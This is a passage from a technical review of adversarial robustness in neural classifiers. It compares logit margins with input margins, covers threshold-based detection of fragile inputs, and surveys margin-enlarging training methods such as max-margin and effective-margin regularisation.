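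The same bounds give two thresholds for a perturbation size $\epsilon$. Every input with $m(x) \le a\epsilon$ is fragile, and every input with $m(x) > b\epsilon$ is robust. Suppose a network has $a = 20$ and $b = 60$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, inputs with logit margins up to 0.63 are then fragile, and those with margins above 1.88 are robust. The logit margin does not determine whether an input between the two thresholds is fragile or robust.

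A Lipschitz constant provides a valid $b$, but there is no comparably standard way to prove a useful $a$. One can estimate both by dividing logit margins by measured input margins on a sample of images. The smallest and largest ratios in the sample are not guaranteed to bound the ratios of new images, but percentiles support a weaker claim. If 95 percent of images have ratios between $a$ and $b$, at least 90 percent of randomly chosen pairs have both ratios in that range. Because searches overestimate input margins, the measured ratios are too small, and the true $a$ and $b$ may both be higher.

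The two-sided bound is enough to order well-separated pairs, but a network can be margin-consistent even when the ratio of logit margin to input margin varies widely. If the logit margin is the square of the input margin and the input margins run from 0.1 to 10, the ratios also run from 0.1 to 10. The bounds then guarantee the order only for pairs whose logit margins differ by more than a factor of 100, although the logit margin orders every pair correctly.

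### The local-isometry hypothesis

Why do the two margins agree so well on most robust networks? Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the feature extractor behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances, apart from a constant scaling factor. Let $x'$ be the closest boundary point to the image $x$. The hypothesis is that

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_p = \kappa\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_p ,$$

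at least for movements perpendicular to the boundary. If $h(x')$ is also the closest boundary point to $h(x)$ in feature space, the input margin is $\kappa$ times the feature-space margin. With equally spaced class weights, it is then proportional to the logit margin too.

This argument requires $\kappa$ to be the same for every image. If the feature extractor preserves distances around each image but scales them by a factor that differs between images, the logit margin can still rank the images in the wrong order.

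The argument also requires $h(x')$ to be the closest boundary point in feature space, and preserving distances does not ensure this. Ngnawé and colleagues derive this condition from the claim that a local isometry is a bijection, but a map can preserve distances and still leave much of the feature space unreachable. The two-feature network is a counterexample because it satisfies the equation with $\kappa = 1$ at both 0.3 and −2, yet its logit margins rank these two inputs in the wrong order.

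Ngnawé and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring how far the features move between each image and the closest adversarial example found for it. The table shows Kendall's correlation between this feature distance and each of the two margins on the 19 CIFAR-10 networks.

| Networks | Input margin and feature distance | Feature distance and logit margin | Input margin and logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
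| Ding and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Other 17 | 0.66 to 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.82 |

The two outliers have the lowest values in every column, as the hypothesis predicts. But a rank correlation cannot show that distances are preserved, because it would equal 1 even if the feature distance were the square of the input margin. A direct test would be whether the ratio of feature distance to input margin is nearly the same for all images.

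Some results also fit the hypothesis poorly. If the logit margin followed the input margin only because both followed the feature distance, the correlation between the two margins would normally be the weakest of the three pairwise correlations. In five of the 17 other networks, it is the strongest. In one of these, the two margins have correlations of 0.66 and 0.69 with the feature distance, but 0.78 with each other. The feature extractor must therefore preserve some information about the input margin that the feature distance does not capture.

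### No comparison with ordinary networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks trained for robustness, because nearly all of an ordinary network's decisions are fragile at the usual perturbation sizes. If every image is fragile at 8/255, there are no robust images to separate from the fragile ones, and the AUROC is undefined.

That is a good reason not to use an ordinary network for detection at 8/255, but Kendall's correlation would still be defined because it depends only on order. Smaller perturbations would also restore both groups. For example, perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 were enough to flip roughly half the decisions of the normally trained network that Paiton and colleagues studied.

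The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it cannot show that adversarial training produces the agreement between the margins. Ordinary networks might have equally high correlations at much smaller distances, or no correlation at all, and the theorems on fragile networks don't determine which. Ranking an ordinary network's inputs by logit margin therefore requires first measuring the correlation on that network.

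### Work since 2024

No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared by December 2026. Two papers from 2026 deal with related questions, but neither compares logit margins with measured input margins.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that an input can have both an arbitrarily large logit margin and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant. They argue that a logit margin can therefore fail to reveal instability around an image. Their theorem shows that such a network and input exist, but does not estimate how often this happens in trained networks. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is close. If the logit margin oscillates between 100 and 101 over a tiny distance, its slope is very large, but the decision stays the same.

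Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, apply the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report Kendall correlations between logit margins and feature-space margins of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These values look similar to those of Ngnawé and colleagues, but both margins depend only on the features and the linear head, so the correlations would be the same even if an invisible change to the pixels could reverse every diagnosis.

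## Using the proxy, and repairing it when it fails

If a network's logit margins rank inputs well by robustness, a single logit-margin threshold can separate most fragile inputs from most robust ones. Finding that threshold requires measuring the input margins of a few hundred inputs, and the threshold is valid only for that network and data source.

### Setting a threshold

A working procedure looks like this.

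1. Draw a random sample of inputs from the source that the network will face, and measure their input margins with a search such as FAB, in the norm that matters.
2. Compute the Kendall correlation between input margins and logit margins. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the estimate changes little with sample size, so a few hundred inputs are enough to expose a network with weak rank agreement.
3. Choose a perturbation size $\epsilon$ and label each sampled input fragile or robust.
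4. Set the threshold so that it catches the desired share of the fragile inputs, such as 95 percent.
5. Count the misses and false alarms on a second sample.
6. Flag every new input whose logit margin is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the first sample has 500 inputs, 250 of them fragile. The threshold is the 238th smallest logit margin among the fragile ones. The share of fragile inputs it catches in new data has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If only 20 of the 500 were fragile, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the number of fragile inputs matters more than the size of the sample.

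The share of flagged inputs that are actually fragile depends on how common fragile inputs are. For example, a threshold might catch 95 percent of fragile inputs and wrongly flag 20 percent of robust ones. If 4,000 of 10,000 inputs are fragile, it flags 5,000 inputs, and 76 percent of them are fragile. If only 500 are fragile, it flags 2,375, and only 20 percent of them are. Apparent false alarms are worth attacking again with a stronger method, because some may be fragile inputs that the search failed to break.

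Misses should also be counted separately for each class. Ngnawé and colleagues compared classes in two networks, one with strong rank agreement and one with weak. In the first, the correlation stayed high within every class, and the logit margins showed which classes were least robust. In the second, the correlation differed widely between classes.

A separate threshold for each predicted class can sometimes help. In the two-feature network from the first section, no single threshold works, but thresholds of $10\epsilon$ for class A and $\epsilon$ for class B separate fragile from robust inputs perfectly. Per-class thresholds require enough measured inputs in every class, and they can't correct a poor ranking within a class.

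### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacks

Measuring robust accuracy on 10,000 images normally requires attacking every image the network classifies correctly. Ngnawé and colleagues propose an algorithm that attacks only about 500.

1. Choose 500 images at random and measure their input margins.
2. Consider only thresholds that catch at least 80 percent of the fragile images in this sample. For each one, compute the share of sampled images that are correctly classified and have a logit margin above the threshold.
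3. Keep the threshold that brings this share closest to the sample's measured robust accuracy.
4. Report the share of all 10,000 images that are correctly classified and above the threshold.

For most networks, the average error over ten random samples was already below 2 percentage points with 300 attacked images. The estimates were poor for the two networks with weak correlations, those by Ding and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

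The algorithm's estimate is accurate when misses and false alarms cancel. Suppose the network classifies all 10,000 images correctly and half are fragile. A threshold that catches 90 percent of the fragile images and wrongly flags 10 percent of the robust ones leaves 500 fragile and 4,500 robust images above it. The algorithm then estimates that 50 percent of the images are robust, which is correct even though 1,000 images are on the wrong side of the threshold.

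On a network with weak rank agreement, catching even 80 percent of the fragile images might require flagging 60 percent of the robust ones. That leaves 1,000 fragile and 2,000 robust images above the threshold, and the estimate falls to 30 percent. A lower threshold would restore the balance, but the algorithm excludes thresholds that catch fewer than 80 percent of the fragile images. This restriction probably explains much of the failure.

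Without the restriction, a match would be possible on any sample, but a weak ranking would still make the estimate noisy, because its error comes from images where the threshold and the attack disagree. If they disagree on 10 percent of images, split evenly between misses and false alarms, 500 attacks give a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the logit margin carried no information and half the images were robust, they would disagree on half the images, and the standard error would be about 3 points.

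The alternative is to attack 500 images and report their robust accuracy without using logit margins. When half the images are robust, this estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using the logit margin therefore gives a better estimate when the ranking is good but a worse one when it is bad. Even with a good ranking the saving is moderate, because attacking about 1,200 images without using the margin would give the same standard error of 1.4 points.

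The threshold also works without labels. The share of unlabelled inputs above it estimates the share of the network's decisions that are robust, whether or not they are correct.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

Networks with the same architecture can need very different thresholds. The lowest and highest CIFAR-10 thresholds given in the first section, 1.20 and 11.04, both belong to ResNet-18 networks. The CIFAR-100 thresholds vary less, from 1.36 to 3.42.

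The threshold reflects how fast the logit margin shrinks on the way to the decision boundary. For an image with an $\ell_\infty$ input margin of 8/255, a logit margin of 11.04 shrinks at an average rate of 352 per unit of distance, while a logit margin of 1.20 shrinks at an average rate of 38. The lower threshold would miss many fragile images on the steeper network, and the higher one would flag many images unnecessarily on the other network.

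Some changes to a network have a known effect on the threshold. Temperature scaling with temperature $T$, for example, divides the threshold by $T$. Fine-tuning can change the slopes unevenly, so it requires new measurements. Changing $\epsilon$ requires a new threshold but no new attacks, provided the original search measured distances without an upper limit.

### Learning a better score from the features

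When the logit margin ranks inputs poorly, the features may still contain the information needed to rank them. For the two weak networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the last hidden representation. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

The small network has five fully connected layers of 512 units and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the measured input margin. The data were 5,000 random training images, with 1,000 held out for validation. The table compares the two scores at 8/255. Its last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the fragile ones.

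| Network | Score | Correlation with input margin | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

The repair lowers the false-alarm rate on Xu and colleagues' network to about that of the worst of the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks. On Ding and colleagues' network, the pseudo-margin still flags half of the robust images, which is too many for most uses. Both networks' correlations remain below 0.68, the lowest correlation among the other networks.

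Measuring the 5,000 input margins takes most of the computing time. At the speeds that Croce and Hein reported for FAB on CIFAR-10, this would take 1.7 hours with ten restarts and 17 hours with a hundred. Afterwards, the pseudo-margin adds only a small computation to each prediction.

The logit margin is always zero on the decision boundary, but the regression does not ensure that a pseudo-margin is even low there, especially for inputs unlike the small network's training images. The pseudo-margin therefore needs its own check on a fresh sample, just as a threshold does.

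### Scores that use the local slope

Another way to improve on the logit margin is to account for how steeply the scores change around the input. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, define the attackability margin, which does this for two-class text classifiers. They consider an attacker who paraphrases a text. A second language model, the reference model, represents each text as a vector, and the distance between the original's vector and the paraphrase's measures how much the meaning has changed.

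Let $\gamma$ be the feature-space margin of the classifier under attack, and let $\sqrt\Sigma$ be the largest movement of its features towards the boundary per unit of change in meaning. The attackability margin is

$$Z = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\Sigma}}, \qquad \Sigma = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w, \qquad B = J_P^\top J_P .$$

Here $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ describe how the classifier's features and the reference model's vector change along a chosen set of paraphrase directions. If both models were linear in these directions, $Z$ would equal the smallest change in meaning that brings the text to the boundary.

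For example, a text with $\gamma = 2$ and $\sqrt\Sigma = 8$ has an attackability margin of 0.25, while one with $\gamma = 1$ and $\sqrt\Sigma = 2$ has 0.5. The first text has twice the feature-space margin but needs half the change in meaning.

For images, one can replace the change in meaning with the Euclidean distance between pixel values. $B$ then becomes the identity matrix, and $Z$ becomes the first-order estimate of the input margin. Like that estimate, $Z$ relies on slopes at a single point, so curvature can make it inaccurate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari bound the effect of curvature with a remainder $r$. In their smooth model, a change in meaning of size $\eta$ is enough to flip the prediction if $\eta\sqrt\Sigma > \gamma + r$, and not enough if $\eta\sqrt\Sigma < \gamma - r$. Real paraphrases are discrete, so a point that crosses the boundary in the smooth model may not correspond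 to any text.

Asante and colleagues use a simpler measure of slope that needs no gradients. For an image $x$ and an altered copy $\tilde x$, such as a flipped or cropped version, their stability score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert_2 + c},$$

where $f$ is the vector of logits and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant of any neighbourhood that contains both images. A high score therefore proves that the logits change steeply somewhere nearby, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because the altered copy may lie in a harmless direction.

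Unlike the attackability margin, this score does not include the distance to the boundary. In the two-feature network, the inputs 0.3 and 5 both have a score of about 10 under a small shift, although their input margins are 0.3 and 5. Dividing the logit margin by the score would recover both distances here, but in general it would give only an estimate, with an error that depends on the chosen alteration.

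Asante and colleagues designed the score to choose which training images to perturb during adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, when they perturbed only 20 percent of the images in each training batch. The attack was 50-step projected gradient descent, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Random choice | Logit margin | Stability score | All images perturbed |
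|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.8 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.8 | 5.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 |

Choosing images by logit margin beat choosing them at random only on CIFAR-100. The stability score did better on all four datasets, and on CIFAR-100 training took 16 minutes with it, compared with 37 when perturbing every image. These results are about which images help train a network that is still changing. They don't show that the stability score ranks a finished network's inputs by their input margins, which would require measuring those margins.

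### Lung-tissue slides without measured input margins

Sabouri Rad and colleagues classify slides of lung tumours into five subtypes. They cut 143 slides into 203,226 patches, and their network combines the patches of each slide into one representation. During training, they give extra weight to slides with small logit margins because they assume that the network's decisions on these slides are fragile.

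The study defines the input margin but reports no search for it and no attack on the slides. Its correlations involve only logit and feature-space margins. One training term uses perturbations, but it applies them to the features, so it doesn't test how far a slide's pixels can change before the diagnosis changes. The study therefore provides no evidence that small logit margins identify the slides whose diagnosis is easiest to alter.

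Their validation correlation of 0.64 is also surprisingly low for two quantities that differ only in how they account for the spacing of the class weights. A correlation of 0.64 means they order about 18 percent of slide pairs differently. Uneven spacing between the five classes could cause the disagreement, and chance could contribute because the validation set is only part of the 143 slides.

The best network reached 95.9 percent accuracy on the original collection, but none exceeded 80.1 percent on slides from another source. A hospital that wanted to use a logit threshold would need to run adversarial attacks on a sample of its own slides and also test the effects of ordinary variation in staining and scanning.

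### What replaces the input margin for text

Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in every pixel. One alternative is to use a reference model to measure how much the meaning changes, as in the attackability margin. Another is to fix a set of realistic edits and measure the margin after applying them.

*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for multiple-choice questions. It edits questions by adding typing errors, inserting distracting text or changing the format. The option margin, computed on the edited question, is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. A small positive value means that the model is still right but another answer scores almost as high.

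To decide which option margins are small, they compute the margins on edited questions held out from training and set the cutoff, $\gamma$, at their 25th percentile. They chose a percentile because raw margins vary between models and tasks. A quarter of the held-out questions therefore fall below the cutoff however robust the model is, so the cutoff does not correspond to a fixed amount of editing.

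The method gives each edited question a weight of $\sigma((\gamma - \Delta)/\kappa)$, where $\Delta$ is the question's option margin, $\kappa$ controls how sharp the cutoff is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a margin of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.12. The weight multiplies the probabilities of the wrong answers. Averaging these weighted probabilities separately for each correct option gives a matrix that shows which wrong answers receive probability when each option is correct, and training penalises the matrix's spectral norm.

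Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method by adding it to three existing training methods, using three language models and two question sets. It reduced the weighted probability of wrong answers in all 18 comparisons. Rescaling the logits alone can change that measure, so accuracy is better evidence. On edited questions, accuracy for the worst-performing answer option rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was from 26.7 to 36.1 percent, although results for that model varied by about 9 points between runs.

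Their theoretical bound applies to average risk under the chosen edits, so it gives no safe distance for an individual question. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a failed search over paraphrases does not prove robustness either. If a search fails on all of 300 randomly chosen texts, we can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed on less than about 1 percent of texts from the same population, but a better search might still succeed often.

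### Shifted data, crafted inputs and missing guarantees

Ngnawé and colleagues measured correlations and thresholds on test images from the same source as the training data, and left other sources to future work. A new camera or patient population can change both the logit margins and the share of fragile inputs. Attacking a sample of recent unflagged inputs directly tests whether the threshold still works. In the earlier example with 4,000 fragile inputs, about 4 percent of the unflagged ones were fragile, so finding 15 among 100 would mean that the threshold no longer performs as it did when it was measured.

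Inputs crafted to fool the score are harder to handle. If a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ changes the predicted class, the altered input has an input margin of at most $\epsilon$, because the original input lies within that distance and is classified differently. A detector that flagged every input with a true input margin of at most $\epsilon$ would therefore always catch it. But a logit threshold can miss it if the attacker continues past the boundary to a point where the wrong class has a large lead.

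The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues found while measuring input margins had logit margins well below the thresholds. This is a weak test because FAB looks for points close to the boundary, where logit margins are small. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who instead maximizes the wrong-class margin within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$.

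If the logits have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, this attacker cannot push the margin above $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. Flagging every input whose margin is at or below that value therefore catches every successful attack within the limit, but it also raises a false alarm on every unaltered input whose certified radius is at most $\epsilon$. On a CIFAR-10 network with $L = 1$, Zhang and colleagues report false alarms on 10.5 percent of unaltered images at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 58.5 percent at 0.5 and 95 percent at 1.

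For ordinary networks, where no useful value of $L$ is known, they estimate the slope with an attack of their own. Let $q$ be the logit margin of the received input, and let $q'$ be the lead of the same class after a ten-step attack of size at most $\epsilon$. The simpler of their two detectors flags the input when

$$q + q' \le \sqrt2\,L'\epsilon, \qquad L' = \frac{q-q'}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon} .$$

Substituting $L'$ into the inequality reduces it to $q' \le 0$, so the detector flags an input exactly when the ten-step attack removes its class's lead. This amounts to testing whether the input margin is at most $\epsilon$. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector flagged 29.5 percent of unaltered images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 92.7 percent at $\epsilon = 0.5$, because so many of them have input margins that small. Adversarial training lowered the second detector's false-alarm rate at $\epsilon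 = 0.5$ from 93.6 to 32.2 percent.

When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks to maximize the wrong-class margin, none got past either detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8 percent did on ImageNet. These results don't extend to a plain logit threshold, which lacks the second attack that reveals a nearby boundary.

Even without an attacker or a change in the data, a threshold set to catch 95 percent of fragile inputs misses about one in twenty of them. Applications where such a miss is unacceptable need a certified radius. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the logit margin to choose which inputs to test first with stronger attacks or formal verification.

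## Choosing which margin to enlarge in training

Training can enlarge the margin in output space, feature space or input space, but enlarging one doesn't necessarily enlarge the others. The logit margin equals the input margin multiplied by the average rate at which the logit gap falls between the input and the decision boundary. Training can therefore increase the logit margin by moving the boundary away from the data or by making the scores steeper, but steeper scores don't make a decision harder to change.

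### Lowering the loss by inflating the logits

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. In the two-feature network from the first section, the logit margins of 3 and 2 give losses of 0.049 and 0.127. Multiplying the head's weights by 10 lowers both losses below $10^{-8}$ but leaves the input margins unchanged.

Inflation also slows further improvement. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 but only $2\times10^{-9}$ at 20, so training then barely moves the boundary. Liu and Chan (2022) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* that this is one reason ordinary training leaves images close to the boundary.

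Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all the weights, is the usual way to limit their growth. On a small MNIST network, Liu and Chan found that raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 from 4.7 to 48.4 percent. Raising it to 0.1 lowered that accuracy to 34.1 percent and accuracy on unchanged images from 96.5 to 77.9 percent.

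### Margin and Consistency Supervision

Training can enlarge the logit margin without inflation. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first, $\max(0, 1-m)^2$, penalises logit margins below 1. The second penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for an image and for a slightly noisy and blurred copy.

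On CIFAR-100, the average logit margin rose by 58 percent, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the length of the logit vector rose by only 5 to 6 percent, so inflation can explain only a small part of the increase in margin. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 63.4 to 69.2 percent. On images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects, the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-Tiny rose from 24.8 to 31.3 percent.

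The logit margin may account for little of the improvement. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy on unchanged images rose from 75.5 percent to 75.9 with the margin term alone, 76.2 with the consistency term alone, and 77.7 with both. On CIFAR-10, the gains under corruption were also larger for noise and blur, which were included in training, than for other corruptions.

Khazem ran no adversarial attack, so none of this is evidence about worst-case input margins. The paper proves a version of the Lipschitz certificate, but its experiments use the average change in the logits under random noise instead of the bound on the slope. With sensitivity measured this way, the ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03.

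An average over random directions can be far below the steepest slope. If a score has a slope of 70 in one direction of a 3,072-dimensional input and is flat in all the others, random noise changes it by only about 1 per unit of distance, but an attacker would use the steep direction. The paper also gives the same pair of margins for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, so one pair is probably mislabelled.

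### Normalising the last layer

A network trained to enlarge its feature-space margin can do so merely by scaling up its features. To prevent this, *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or, 2020) divides the margin by $R$, the length of the longest feature vector in the current training batch.

If the true class $y$ leads its strongest rival $j$ by at least 1, the normalised distance is at least $1/(\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2 R)$. Weinstein and colleagues make this bound larger by adding the penalty

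$$\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2^2\,R^2$$

to cross-entropy. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves the penalty unchanged.

Scaling individual features can still lower the penalty without changing any logit. For the inputs 0.3 and −2, the two-feature network has a squared weight distance of 101 and a longest feature vector of length 2, so the penalty is 404. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its head weight by 10 reduces the squared weight distance to 2 and increases the longest feature length to 3, so the penalty falls to 18.

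Weinstein and colleagues chose the last layer because distances there are exact, whereas linear estimates at the input become inaccurate far from the boundary. They report better accuracy on three image datasets and six text tasks. They also speed up training by updating the weights only on the examples in each batch that are closest to the boundary in feature space. This selection needs no normalisation because it depends only on the order of the distances.

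### Effective-margin regularisation

Liu and Chan penalise the slope of the scores with respect to the input. What they call the effective margin is the first-order estimate of the Euclidean input margin, and their training loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\sum_k \lVert\nabla_x f_k(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies the penalty by 100, so the penalty discourages inflating the logits. Weight decay also discourages large weights, but it does not directly limit the slope at each training image.

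Computing the penalty takes one gradient per class. For large networks, Liu and Chan instead penalise the gradient of a weighted average of the logits, which takes only one gradient. This shortcut can miss a gap between logits that changes quickly with the input. For example, if two equally weighted logits have slopes of 1 and −1, their average has a slope of zero, although the gap between them changes by 2 per unit of input.

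The table shows their results on small networks. Each method without the slope penalty uses the weight decay that gave it the highest accuracy under attack. Accuracies are percentages, and the attacks have $\ell_\infty$ sizes of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged images | Projected gradient descent | Average effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
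| MNIST | Usual | 96.5 | 48.4 | 1.31 |
| MNIST | Large-margin loss on the output | 98.0 | 60.6 | 1.91 |
| MNIST | Slope penalty | 97.5 | 87.6 | 2.24 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7 | 92.6 | 2.34 |
| MNIST | Adversarial with slope penalty | 98.7 | 92.8 | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Usual | 55.8 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Slope penalty | 69.8 | 16.4 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63.6 | 32.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with slope penalty | 62.8 | 33.4 | 1.08 |

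The penalty helps a great deal in ordinary training and very little in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone reached effective margins between 1.03 and 1.22, depending on weight decay, so the 1.08 reached with the penalty added is not a clear improvement. Average margins also need to be read alongside accuracy, because the largest in the MNIST comparison, 3.21, came from a network that classified only 17.8 percent of images correctly.

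On a larger CIFAR-10 network, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.3 to 52.2 percent and lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 87.4 to 85.7 percent. A rival method that normalises both features and class weights was more accurate under 100-step projected gradient descent, at 59.8 percent compared with 54.6, but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack, at 51.9 percent.

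A gentle slope at the training images does not guarantee that the boundary is far from them. In the earlier pair of networks with identical features, the fragile network has the gentler slope at every training example, so the penalty would favour it.

### A margin loss at several layers

Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order estimate itself into the loss, at any chosen set of layers. For an example with true class $y$, they minimise

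$$\sum_l \max_{j\neq y}\,\max\left\{0,\ \gamma_l - \frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\varepsilon+\lVert\nabla_{x^l} f_y(x)-\nabla_{x^l} f_j(x)\rVert_q}\right\},$$

where $\gamma_l$ is the distance they demand at layer $l$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In some experiments they add up the penalties over the rival classes instead of taking the largest. With $\gamma_l = 2$, a correctly classified example at an estimated distance of 3 incurs no penalty, while one at 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1.5. A misclassified example 0.5 beyond the boundary incurs 2.5.

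Scaling the logits no longer lowers this loss, apart from the negligible effect of $\varepsilon$. But differentiating the gradient in the denominator takes a lot of memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant in each weight update and recompute it at the next step. Each update therefore widens the logit gap without directly flattening the slope. They found that using the full derivative made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. With the shortcut, training took 20 to 60 percent longer than with cross-entropy.

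Their MNIST experiments compared networks trained for a margin only at the input with networks trained for margins at all the hidden layers and the output. The networks with hidden-layer margins did better in every test, including attacks on the input. When 80 percent of the training labels were replaced with wrong ones, the best of these networks reached 96.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.9 percent for cross-entropy. With only 68 training images, the advantage was about 3.7 percentage points.

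The CIFAR-10 experiments applied the margin loss at five layers, including the input and output. The average estimated distance to the boundary rose at all three plotted layers, and at the input it rose from about 70 to about 100 on test images. The target distances were between 5,000 and 20,000, so the loss probably never reached its cutoff at the input and kept pushing examples that were already far from the boundary. The increases at hidden layers are harder to interpret because the loss does not normalise activations.

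Elsayed and colleagues tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On ImageNet, accuracy under the single-step attack at size 0.1 rose from 33 to 44 percent. Both attacks can fail when logits are large, so these results may overstate the gain.

### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues search for the decision boundary and measure each correctly classified image's distance from it. Their objective penalises the amount by which this distance falls below a cap, $d_{\max}$. For misclassified images, it uses the ordinary classification loss.

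To increase a distance found by search, one needs to know how it depends on the weights $\theta$. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and let $m$ be the logit margin of the true class. For a smooth network and the Euclidean norm,

$$\nabla_\theta d_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(x+\delta^*)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x+\delta^*)\rVert_2} .$$

If a weight update raises the logit gap at the boundary point by 0.2 and the gap has a slope of 4 there, the boundary moves about 0.05 farther from the input. ReLU networks are not smooth, but Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the closest boundary point with a suitable update still increases the margin.

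Each training step then works as follows.

1. Separate the correctly classified images in the batch from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correct image, run projected gradient descent at the distance recorded for that image in the previous pass, then search along the resulting direction for the boundary.
3. If the distance is below the cap, add the boundary point to the batch with the image's true label.
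4. Update the weights using cross-entropy on the original images and the boundary points.

Step 4 leaves out the formula's division by the slope. It still pushes the boundary away from each image, but it does not weight the images as the gradient of the margin would.

Standard adversarial training uses a fixed perturbation size. When that size exceeds an image's margin, lowering the loss at that size can leave the boundary where it is or even bring it closer to the image. To test this, Ding and colleagues measured the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of training, 37.8 percent of the margins were below 0.05 with a fixed size of 2.5, compared with 20.4 percent for their method with a cap of 3. A fixed size of 2.5 is very demanding, so the difference might be smaller at more usual sizes.

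Their $\ell_\infty$ results show the practical advantage. The table gives accuracy in percent under their own collection of projected gradient descent attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unchanged images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed size, 16/255 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| Fixed size, 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Max-margin, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
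| Max-margin, cap 20/255 | 86.6 | 46.9 | 16.6 |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 |

Training with too large a fixed perturbation size ruins the network, but setting the margin cap too high does little harm. Gradually increasing the perturbation size to 24/255 also avoids the collapse, and gave 58.4 percent accuracy on unchanged images and 41.1 percent under attacks of size 8/255. However, max-margin training is not the best choice when the attack size is known. Liu and Chan left it out of their comparison because it does worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

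### Dynamics-aware robust training

Moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. Xu and colleagues quantify this with the speed of the boundary relative to each training image. Their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), gives priority to the images with the smallest margins. For a correctly classified image at distance $d$ from the boundary, the margin loss is

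$$\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha d}\quad\text{if } d<\gamma,\qquad 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

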